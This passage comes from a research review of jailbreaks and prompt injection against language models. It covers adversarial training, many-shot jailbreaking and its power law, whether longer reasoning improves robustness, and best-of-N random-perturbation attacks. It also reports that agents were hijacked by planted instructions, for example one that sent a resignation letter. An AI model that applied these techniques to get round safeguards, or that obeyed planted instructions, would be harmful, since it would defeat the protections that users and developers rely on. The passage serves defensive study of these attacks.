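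| Trained against | Added sentence succeeds | Word swaps succeed | Average edits needed | Ranking quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.1% | 97.9% | 62 | 61.5 |
| Changed embeddings | 20.1% | 97.6% | 76 | 62.2 |
| Word swaps | 21.8% | 88.3% | 178 | 61.5 |
| Added text | 0.2% | 100% | 52 | 61.9 |
| A combination | 0.3% | 94.5% | 151 | 62.4 |

Training against added text almost stopped that attack from working but made word-swap attacks slightly easier. Training against word swaps nearly tripled the number of edits an attacker needed but did not protect against added sentences. Training against both attacks together, along with simple typing errors, protected against both.

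Transfer was better in the reward models, where training against added text also made word swaps harder. Combined training reduced the success rate of gradient-guided swaps, which it included, from 95% to 65%. But it did not include swaps that another language model proposed because they fit the context, and their success rate only fell from 99% to 97%, although they needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues warn that tests with a smaller search can make a model look much more robust than it is.

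Unlike the chat models in earlier studies, the scoring models lost little or no usefulness. The rerankers got slightly better at ranking, and the reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. This may be because scoring models cannot refuse, whereas a chat model can learn to resist attacks by refusing too much.

More robust reward models could also help with safety training. A chatbot in training can learn to produce answers that its reward model overrates, much as an attacker would. In the study, an AI judge preferred chatbots trained with the more robust reward models to those trained with ordinary ones, by 46% to 40% in one comparison, with the rest ties. The study did not compare the robustness of different model sizes, so it does not show whether a larger model would learn a more general defence from the same training.

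### Retraining a browser agent against an automated attacker

The closest parallel to the Go experiments in a commercial product is OpenAI's work on Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read email for its user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack this agent, rewarding it when an attack succeeded. The attacker can test an injection in a simulator, see how the agent would reason and act, and revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work.

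In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. Some attacks guided the agent through dozens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found.

This approach addresses the bottleneck that Tseng and colleagues ran into, the resources needed to find new attacks. OpenAI expects its attacker to improve as the underlying models do, so more capable models could help the defence even if capability alone doesn't make an agent robust. The company can also show its attacker the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. But outsiders only need to find one attack that OpenAI has missed, and in Go, newly trained attackers kept finding attacks that the defences had missed.

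OpenAI has not published attack success rates from before and after the retraining. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected an injection and warned the user, but that a spokesperson declined to say whether successful injections had measurably fallen. There is therefore no public evidence on how well the retrained agent resists unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams.

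OpenAI also has not published a figure for any loss of usefulness, but its advice to users implies that there is some loss. It recommends that they keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, carefully check its requests for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks rather than broad discretion over their email.

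## Many-shot jailbreaking and long contexts

Adversarial training mostly protects a model against attacks like the ones it trained on, and changes to a product can make new attacks possible. During 2023, the largest context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once, grew from about 4,000 tokens (roughly a long essay) to 10 million (enough for several novels). *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack that these longer windows made practical. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Long prompts are useful partly because of this ability, so the attack is a good test of whether better capabilities can make a model easier to manipulate.

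### How the attack works

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker writes an invented dialogue in which a user asks harmful questions and an assistant answers all of them, then adds the real request at the end. Each question with its answer is one shot, and the attacker sends the whole dialogue to the model as a single prompt. If the model continues the pattern, it will answer the real request too.

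Anil and colleagues generated hundreds of examples using a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0. They tried to make it answer harmful questions, insult users who had asked something innocent, and give yes-or-no answers that express traits such as psychopathy.

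"Many-shot Jailbreaking" summarises its Claude 2.0 results as no success with five shots and consistent success with 256, but the detailed results are less uniform. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 gave a harmful answer to questions on four topics, with one prompt per question at each prompt length.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
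| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Success rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. Insults were much easier to get, with about eight shots producing them more than half the time and 256 shots more than 90% of the time. On the psychopathy questions, about 128 shots were enough to get the unwanted answer nearly every time from all five models.

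Some members of the team repeated the test with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The best earlier attack in HarmBench's published results had succeeded on 2%.

The examples don't have to be on the same topic as the attacker's real question. When Anil and colleagues asked questions about deception, examples from the other three topics still worked, though examples about discrimination alone did not. The attack requires a way to insert an invented dialogue, which ordinary chat websites did not offer at the time. In its post *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic says it published the research partly because others would probably soon discover such a simple attack.

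### The power law

Anil and colleagues also wanted to predict how many shots an attack needs, even where success is still too rare to observe. They measured the probability P that a model gives to a particular harmful answer after n shots. On every task, the average negative logarithm of this probability roughly followed the formula

-log P = C × n^(-a)

where C and a are constants for a given model and task. C is the value after one shot, so a larger C means that the harmful answer is less likely to begin with. The exponent a determines how quickly more examples make it likelier. On a graph where both axes are logarithmic, the formula gives a straight line. C sets its height and a sets its slope.

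Suppose C = 8 and a = 0.5 (invented values). After 4 shots, -log P is 8/2 = 4, so the probability is e^(-4), or about 2%. After 64 shots it is e^(-1), or 37%, and after 256 shots it is e^(-0.5), or 61%. The table compares this model with one whose C is twice as large and one whose exponent is half as large.

| Shots | C = 8, a = 0.5 | C = 16, a = 0.5 | C = 8, a = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
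| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

Doubling C moves each result down one row, so the attacker needs four times as many shots for the same probability. This delays the attack without changing the trend. Halving the exponent flattens the trend, so the attacker needs 64 times as many shots to reach 37% and 256 times as many to reach 61%. With an exponent of zero, extra shots would not help. For very short prompts, however, doubling C protects better than halving the exponent.

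The full formula adds a constant K, which sets a floor for -log P. If K were 1, for example, the probability could never exceed 37%, however long the prompt.

These percentages make most sense for short answers such as yes or no. For long answers, the measured values of -log P were in the hundreds, because any exact wording is very improbable. The formula then describes how strongly extra examples push the model towards harmful answers, but it doesn't give the attack success rate, which Anil and colleagues had to measure separately by sampling answers.

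### Why more examples work better

The attack seems to use the same ability that lets models learn harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when they gave examples of logic problems, trivia and other ordinary questions to the model underlying Claude 2.0. If the same mechanism causes both, developers may struggle to block the attack without making the model worse at learning from examples.

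They also showed that a power law can arise in a simple model of attention, in which one component averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the random error in the average shrinks and the expected success rate approaches a limit, with the remaining gap proportional to 1/n. Nobody has shown that real language models work this way.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) proposes a different formula based on Bayesian updating, the mechanism in Wolf and colleagues' theorem on long prompts. The formula fits about as well as existing ones, and it accurately predicted when examples would bring back an ability that models had been trained to suppress. Since more than one formula fits, forecasts far beyond the tested number of shots are uncertain.

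In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal representation of one harmful question in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B while adding more examples before it. With one example, the representation was close to those of other harmful questions. It moved steadily as they added examples, and with 16 it was among those of harmless questions. They interpret this as a temporary version of what retraining the model on the harmful examples would do.

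### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues measured C and a at several points during ordinary safety training. Both supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning raised C, but neither reduced a. After training, the model was much less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples, but adding examples still raised that probability along a line with the same slope.

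They then tried training models on the attack itself. In one experiment, they used supervised training to teach a model to give harmless answers to prompts with up to ten shots, then tested it on prompts with up to 30. In another, they trained a small version of Claude 2.0 on similar prompts with reinforcement learning. In both cases C rose and a hardly changed. The supervised model learned to give harmless answers so consistently that examples of good behaviour no longer made a difference, but examples of bad behaviour still affected its answers.

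How much this matters depends on the longest prompt that a developer allows. In the worked example, doubling C three times would raise the number of shots needed for a 37% probability from 64 to 4,096. That might be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But an attacker can lower C by adding another jailbreak. When Anil and colleagues combined the examples with an instruction like those Wei and colleagues used to create competing objectives, the success rate rose at every prompt length. Adding strings found by GCG helped the attack greatly when there were no examples, but much less when there were many.

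### More shots, longer windows and larger models

These results involve three separate claims, and the evidence for each is different, so they don't simply show that more advanced models are easier to jailbreak.

There is strong evidence that more shots help an attacker against a given model. Anil and colleagues saw this in models from several companies and on very different tasks, although later work found that attack success does not always rise steadily with the number of shots.

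A longer context window fits more shots, regardless of the model's size or capability. The longest prompts in the study used roughly 340 tokens per example. At that length, a window of 4,000 tokens holds about 12 examples and a window of a million holds about 2,900. With C = 8 and a = 0.5, the probability of a harmful answer would be about 10% with 12 examples and 86% with 2,900. A developer can also change the length limit without changing the number of parameters. Llama 2 70B was ten times the size of Mistral 7B but had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which limited how many shots an attacker could use.

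The calculation for the million-token window assumes that the model makes good use of all that text, which it may not. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents and found that performance had dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models with windows of more than a million. Refusal rates changed unpredictably as prompts grew, and for some models they rose.

There is less evidence that larger models are more susceptible to the *same* number of shots. Anil and colleagues compared Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. The larger ones tended to have larger exponents and so needed fewer shots. With C = 8, even a modest increase in a, from 0.5 to 0.6, would halve the number of shots needed to reach 37%, from 64 to 32.

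But in an appendix to the same study, Anil and colleagues tested an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two ordinary tasks, one of which was school mathematics. A formula with the same exponent for every model size described those results well. The larger models started with better answers but did not learn faster from examples. The formula did not fit the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size may depend on the task. The evidence supports little more than Anil and colleagues' tentative claim that larger models "might be even more susceptible".

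### Long prompts without harmful examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that prompt length mattered more than the content of the examples. This is unexpected if the model learns to misbehave from the examples, because their content should then matter a lot. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 harmful requests that models normally refused, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and averaged the results over five random orderings of the examples.

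They first filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens, and much less on the number of examples. They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers. These worked about as well, and better on the Llama models. Repeating one example many times was also effective on Llama models, as was meaningless placeholder text. The larger Llama models were more vulnerable to the meaningless text, which is some further evidence that larger models can be less robust.

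However, most of these prompts began with an instruction that was a kind of jailbreak. When Kim and colleagues used a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompts approached the maximum length. The study therefore mainly shows that a long prompt makes another jailbreak more effective, whatever text is used to lengthen it. It doesn't show that models learn nothing from harmful examples. Harmless examples may also teach a model something relevant, since they show an assistant answering every question, but this can't explain the results with meaningless text.

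The success rate also rose unsteadily with length, typically peaking at 512 to 1,024 tokens, falling, and rising again near the maximum length. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the attack on Llama 3.1 8B worked best at 64 shots and less well with more. A single power law cannot describe such curves. However, Anil and colleagues fitted their power law to the probability of chosen answers, whereas these later studies counted how often models gave harmful answers, so the results are not directly comparable.

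Safety training may partly explain why harmless examples worked so well. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B was vulnerable to harmful examples but not to harmless ones. Afterwards, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had trained the Llama 3.1 models against many-shot attacks, so the models may have learned to refuse requests that follow a series of harmful answers, but not requests that follow other long prompts. This would be another case of training that covers a known attack but not similar ones.

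*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) also reports that long, harmless contexts weaken models' safety faster than their core capabilities. On a Mistral model, an attack that used only harmless surrounding text succeeded on 54.5% of requests, compared with 12.5% for many-shot jailbreaking.

### Defences

In the original study, Anil and colleagues put a short warning before and after the prompt, telling Claude 2.0 that someone might be trying to trick it. With 205 shots, the warning reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%, while putting 20 examples of refusals at the start only reduced it to 54%. They describe the test questions as being about deception in one place and as covering all four topics in another. They did not measure whether the warning made Claude refuse harmless requests, and the attack was not adaptive.

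Chen and colleagues later showed how much the position of such a reminder matters. They added a single harmful question with a refusal to the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate fell from 63.5% without this defence to 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it after the attacker's request. This fits the earlier result, in which the refusals that did little were at the start and the successful warning was partly at the end.

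The defence hardly affected ordinary performance or the number of harmless requests that models refused. It also reduced the success rate of the gradual Crescendo attack from 100% to zero in one test of GPT-4o. However, the tests used existing attacks that nobody had revised to get around the added refusal, so an attacker who knew about it might still succeed.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) challenges the conclusion that training can't change the exponent. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's, and the examples are more convincing when they include these markers. Ackerman and Panickssery removed the markers from the attacker's text. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including some attacks with imitation markers followed by a proper refusal.

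Training alone greatly flattened the curve and in some cases removed the slope. When the prompt contained 48 examples of an assistant insulting users, two AI judges rated 3% to 4% of the original model's answers appropriate, compared with 97% to 100% of the trained model's. For one set of harmful questions, the share of appropriate answers rose from about 55% to 98%. The trained model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

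Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues did not because their training included imitation markers. Prompt length may be another reason. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 or 65 shots, depending on the type, and tested with no more than 48, while Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. So the newer study doesn't show whether the protection extends to prompts longer than those in training. The curve still sloped slightly for one set of questions, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start working again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is far fewer than many current models accept.

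Developers can also screen prompts with a separate classifier, but long inputs weaken classifiers too. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe texts that classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as inputs grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from harmless text diluting the unsafe part. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when harmless text filled the extra space, but only from 85% to 68% when the unsafe text was repeated instead. An ordinary many-shot prompt, which is full of harmful examples, should therefore be easier for a classifier to catch than a single harmful request after thousands of harmless words.

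### Results on newer models

Many-shot jailbreaking still works on some newer models, but much less often on the commercial ones tested so far. Chen and colleagues report success on about 10% of HarmBench requests with both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% for Qwen2.5 7B. They label all these results as 32-shot, but elsewhere they give 22% for Qwen with 32 shots, so the number of shots is unclear. In a separate test with 256 shots, the attack succeeded on 10.7% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% with DeepSeek-V3. For both models, the success rate still rose with the number of shots.

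The small open models did worst here, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger models learn faster from harmful examples, because the models come from different companies and had different safety training. A larger model could be more susceptible than a smaller one with the same training and still be safer in practice because its developer trained it better. The results cover models released in 2024 and 2025, so they can't show how well the attack works on the leading models of late 2026.

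The commercial models that resisted many-shot attacks were still vulnerable to other attacks that build up context. On the same HarmBench requests, Crescendo succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-4o and 57% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These attacks can react to the model's replies, whereas a many-shot prompt is fixed in advance.

Newer open models also become less safe during long hostile conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user kept pressing for harmful answers. The share of safe responses fell from nearly 100% at the start to about 45% by the eleventh level of the conversation, and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model eventually fell to 15%. The model's safety kept falling even as the simulated user's messages became less openly harmful, so the latest message alone can't explain the decline. But the study doesn't establish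 that the accumulated text is the only cause. The conversations also contained the model's own earlier refusals, unlike the invented dialogue in a many-shot attack, but these refusals did not stop the decline.

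## Longer reasoning as a defence

Much of the recent gain in capability comes from letting models reason before they answer. A reasoning model first writes intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens that the user never sees, and then replies. Developers can make it reason for longer without retraining it, so researchers can test the same model at several reasoning lengths. If capability itself protects a model from manipulation, longer reasoning should provide some of that protection.

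### OpenAI's tests of o1

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. They varied how much reasoning they asked for and, separately, how much effort went into the attack. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

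Most of the tasks had one clear right answer. In the simplest, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore everything inside a marked block of text, which the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, or the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. Each kind of attack had its own measure of effort:

- A many-shot attack filled the block with examples of the wrong behaviour. Effort was the number of tokens.
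- In an automated attack, a smaller reasoning model wrote an attack, learned how the target had responded and tried again, up to 25 times. Effort was the number of attempts.
- "Soft tokens" are lists of numbers that go straight into the model in place of words. The researchers tuned them using the model's parameters, which ordinary users can't do. Effort was the number of soft tokens or of tuning steps.
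- A web page contained planted instructions to output one particular word. Effort was the number of planted instructions.

The many-shot attack on mathematics gave the clearest result. Longer prompts helped the attacker, but at any fixed prompt length, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate of the web-page attack also fell to zero in most settings. More reasoning helped the model resist soft tokens on nearly every task, but an attacker who could use several soft tokens of unlimited size soon succeeded almost every time.

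In some cases, the attack's success rate rose before it fell as the model reasoned for longer. With very little reasoning, o1-mini apparently couldn't follow the attacker's instruction to multiply the answer by seven, so the attack failed for the same reason as many attacks on weak web agents in *WASP*.

By contrast, Zaremba and colleagues say that more pretraining compute has brought little or no robustness without adversarial training. Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning also doesn't require the defender to guess which attack is coming.

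The results were less dramatic when people wrote the attacks. Forty testers tried to get o1-preview to break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 working prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
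|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Finding a successful attack took roughly twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but even at the highest level a skilled person still succeeded about once in 23 attempts. With only 20 successes per level, the difference is about two standard errors if attempts are independent, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

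### Ambiguous rules and wasted reasoning

More reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues gave their automated attacker a harmful request and told it to get any information relevant to that request. One of its first attempts usually removed the harmful intent, for example by turning a question about hiding a dangerous plan from others into a general question about online privacy. The model answered, and the judge counted this as a success because it compared the answer with the original request. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

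Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the model's rules, since OpenAI probably wants the model to answer a general question about privacy. That seems right for this example. But an attacker who can break a harmful project into innocent-looking questions still gets help with it, and no amount of reasoning about each question alone will prevent that.

When the attacks were fixed in advance, the model's robustness to harmful requests did rise almost steadily with more reasoning. The researchers applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests from StrongREJECT and scored each request by the worst tenth of the model's answers.

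Two more exceptions involve unusually short and unusually long reasoning. The testers found a prompt that made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which made a many-shot attack much more effective. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At all but the lowest level, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, which they call "nerd sniping". It is also possible that the hardest cases both lengthened the reasoning and made the attack more likely to work.

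### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set limits ranging from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When a model reached the limit, they cut it off and asked for its final answer. If it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

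As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The share of attacks it resisted when it was told in its prompt to protect a secret also rose, from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made little difference on plain harmful requests; Qwen3 8B refused about 70% at every limit. Wu and colleagues credit the gains mainly to the explicit rules in their prompts against following instructions in the data. This agrees well with the OpenAI results.

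Wu and colleagues object that OpenAI's tests assume the attacker can't see the reasoning, whereas many open models display it. They therefore also counted a failure whenever malicious content appeared in the reasoning, even if the final answer was fine. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. A 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 series went from resisting about 90% of planted instructions to resisting less than 20%. On harmful requests, robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

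Some decline is almost inevitable, because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to reveal something it shouldn't. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a password or dangerous instructions appear in visible reasoning, they have leaked. But an attacker who plants an instruction usually wants the model to act on it, so what the model writes in its reasoning matters much less. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and it makes the fall from 90% to below 20% less alarming than it looks.

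Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act before it finishes, because further reasoning can't undo an action such as sending an email. Wu and colleagues told models that they could call software tools while reasoning, then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, resisted all of these attacks with a limit of 100 reasoning tokens and about 87% with a limit of 8,000. This is only a proof of concept, because the models had no built-in ability to call tools while reasoning. A model limited to 100 tokens also has little room to make any call, safe or unsafe.

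### One model with and without reasoning

In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (December 2025), Young used an automated jailbreak called TEMPEST to attack ten released models, including one closely matched pair, with the same 100 harmful requests. TEMPEST runs several conversations with a model at once, drops the unpromising ones and changes its approach when the model refuses. Each request got up to six parallel conversations of up to five turns, so the success rates reflect the best of many attempts.

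| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 100% |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 billion | 99% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 billion | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 97% |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 billion | 96% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 billion | 73% |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | 55% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 42% |

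Overall, 83.9% of attacks succeeded. Young reports a rank correlation of -0.12 between size and success rate, which is not statistically significant. But with ten models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Without Kimi K2 Thinking, the rates in the table give a correlation of about +0.2, so the sign isn't reliable either. The results rule out the idea that size alone is enough to stop a persistent attacker, but they rule out little else.

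Comparing the two Kimi models gives better evidence about reasoning than comparing MiniMax M2 with Mistral Large 3. Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking have the same developer, architecture and number of parameters, which rules out most other explanations for the gap of 55 percentage points between them, and the gap is too large to be chance. MiniMax M2 and Mistral Large 3 come from different companies, which may have trained them very differently for safety, so reasoning is only one of many possible explanations for the gap between them.

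Young describes the comparison as one model with extended reasoning turned on or off, but the two are separate releases, and training a model to reason can also change how it responds to harmful requests. TEMPEST also sent Kimi K2 Thinking about 28 queries per request, compared with 80 for GPT-OSS 20B, so a longer search might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the results, and a second judge agreed with it on only 79% of a sample. Cogito 2.1, which Young also lists as a reasoning model, hardly resisted the attacks.

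Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, made a stricter comparison using prompt injections from *AgentDojo*. They recorded an agent's work until it read the planted instruction, then restarted the agent from that point many times, with reasoning off and on, so that everything before the injection was identical. The table gives the share of single runs in which the agent carried out at least part of the attacker's task.

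| Agent | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | All four sets | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Banking and workplace chat | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and workplace chat | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano 8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |

Reasoning protected the Qwen3 models, made no real difference to SmolLM3 and made the other two much easier to hijack. The starting points all came from runs of Qwen3 8B without reasoning, so the other agents had to continue work they had not begun. That could distort their absolute hijacking rates, but the starting points were the same with reasoning on and off.

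Even for Qwen3 8B, the improvement may not stop an attacker who can try again. Repeated runs from the same point gave different outcomes in only 7% of cases without reasoning, but in 28% with it. If the attack succeeded half the time in these mixed cases, it would work at least once in about 46% of all cases, with or without reasoning. Reasoning would have made the attack less reliable in many cases where it had always worked, without reducing the number of cases in which the agent could fail.

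*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) also found that reasoning mostly helped the attacker. Turning on reasoning in Qwen-Flash raised the attack success rate in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two kinds of injection in four settings. For one kind of attack on banking tasks, the rate doubled from 33% to 66%. The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated planted tasks but no better at noticing that they were malicious. Sachdeva and colleagues, among others, found the same pattern when they compared larger and smaller models, but here the number of parameters stayed the same.

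### When reasoning helps

Zaremba and colleagues list what a model needs to stay safe under attack. It must be able to tell instructions from data. There must also be rules about what is allowed, and the model must know them and apply them correctly to cases unlike any in its training. Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps a model apply rules, but leave open whether it helps with the other requirements.

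Whether the model had a clear rule to apply may explain much of the disagreement. In the mathematics tasks and in Wu and colleagues' injection tests, the prompt specified which text to ignore, so a model that kept reasoning could check against that rule. In the main *AgentDojo* attack, the planted text is disguised as a message from the user, so the agent first has to work out whether the user wrote it. An agent that gets this wrong may reason carefully about how to carry out the attacker's request. But the clarity of the rule can't fully explain the disagreement, because for Qwen3 8B on banking tasks, reasoning helped more against this disguised attack than against an open command to ignore its earlier instructions.

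A model may not use its reasoning to decide whether to refuse a harmful request. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models and could usually predict from a model's internal state, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would refuse. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. Turning reasoning on made three of the models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and made the fourth refuse more of both. Most of the requests were not jailbreaks, but the result fits the flat curves that Wu and colleagues found for plain harmful requests. In Jia and colleagues' tests, by contrast, Qwen3 8B seemed to decide how to handle injections while reasoning. The difference is probably because an agent can compare a planted instruction with the user's task in the prompt.

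Training can make reasoning more useful as a defence. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size do not explain this. Developers may therefore get more from longer reasoning if they do some adversarial training first. Training on examples of safe reasoning also helps, but can still leave a model vulnerable. In one test in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), it reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 66% to 45% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Without such training, reasoning may not help even when a model is asked to detect attacks. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT models judged whether prompts were attacks,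 and every model did slightly worse when it reasoned briefly first.

Hiding a model's reasoning is safer than showing it, because an attacker who can read the reasoning learns why an attack failed and can write text that imitates the reasoning. Young cites an attack that used visible reasoning to reduce refusals from 98% to below 2%. Newer models have this weakness too. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that planted text resembling an agent's own reasoning misdirected MiniMax-M2.5, a 2026 model, in up to half of runs, while the same instructions worded like a user's request never worked. Reasoning is also hard to keep hidden. Wu and colleagues describe a public competition in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

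## How attacks improve with effort and with the attacker's capability

The people who attacked o1-preview needed roughly twice as many attempts to succeed when the model reasoned for longest. That may stop an attacker who gives up after five tries, but it hardly matters to one who uses a program to make thousands. Attackers can also learn from their failures, or have a more capable model write the attacks for them.

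### Thousands of random attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that takes almost no skill. A program randomly scrambles some letters of a harmful request, changes the capitalisation and adds typing errors, then sends the result to the model. If the model refuses, the program tries again with new random changes, up to 10,000 times. The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every answer that an AI judge flagged as harmful. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained any relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

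Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain English. The attack succeeded on 41% of them within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 attempts, which cost $9 to run, and on 89% within 10,000.

For most models, the attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts roughly followed the formula

-log(ASR) = a × N^(-b)

which has the same form as the power law for many-shot jailbreaking, with attempts in place of shots. Claude's rates of 41% and 78% imply that b is about 0.28. Each hundredfold increase in attempts then divides -log(ASR) by about 3.6, so a million attempts would succeed on about 93% of requests if the trend continued. The constant a varied widely between models, but b was similar for many of them. A formula fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate after 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points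 on average, though it underestimated the rate for the most vulnerable models.

In a test with 500 attempts, making random changes to the text worked on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the same text. When the researchers sent the same text each time and also turned off the randomness in the model's answers, extra attempts barely helped. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) concludes more generally that a best-of-N result is meaningful only if the N attempts are really different. Otherwise, a model that withstood the same attack 100 times could appear to have withstood 100 different ones.

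### Why the power law appears

If every request had a 0.6% chance of working on each attempt, 100 attempts would succeed on 45% of requests, and 1,000 on 99.8%. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 attempts succeeded on close to 45% of requests, but even 10,000 succeeded on only 78%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the slowdown. Each request follows the formula for independent attempts, but some requests are far harder than others. After 100 attempts, a request with a 10% chance per attempt has almost certainly succeeded, while one with a 0.01% chance has only about a 1% chance of having succeeded. The requests that have not yet succeeded are increasingly the hard ones, so the average success rate rises more and more slowly.

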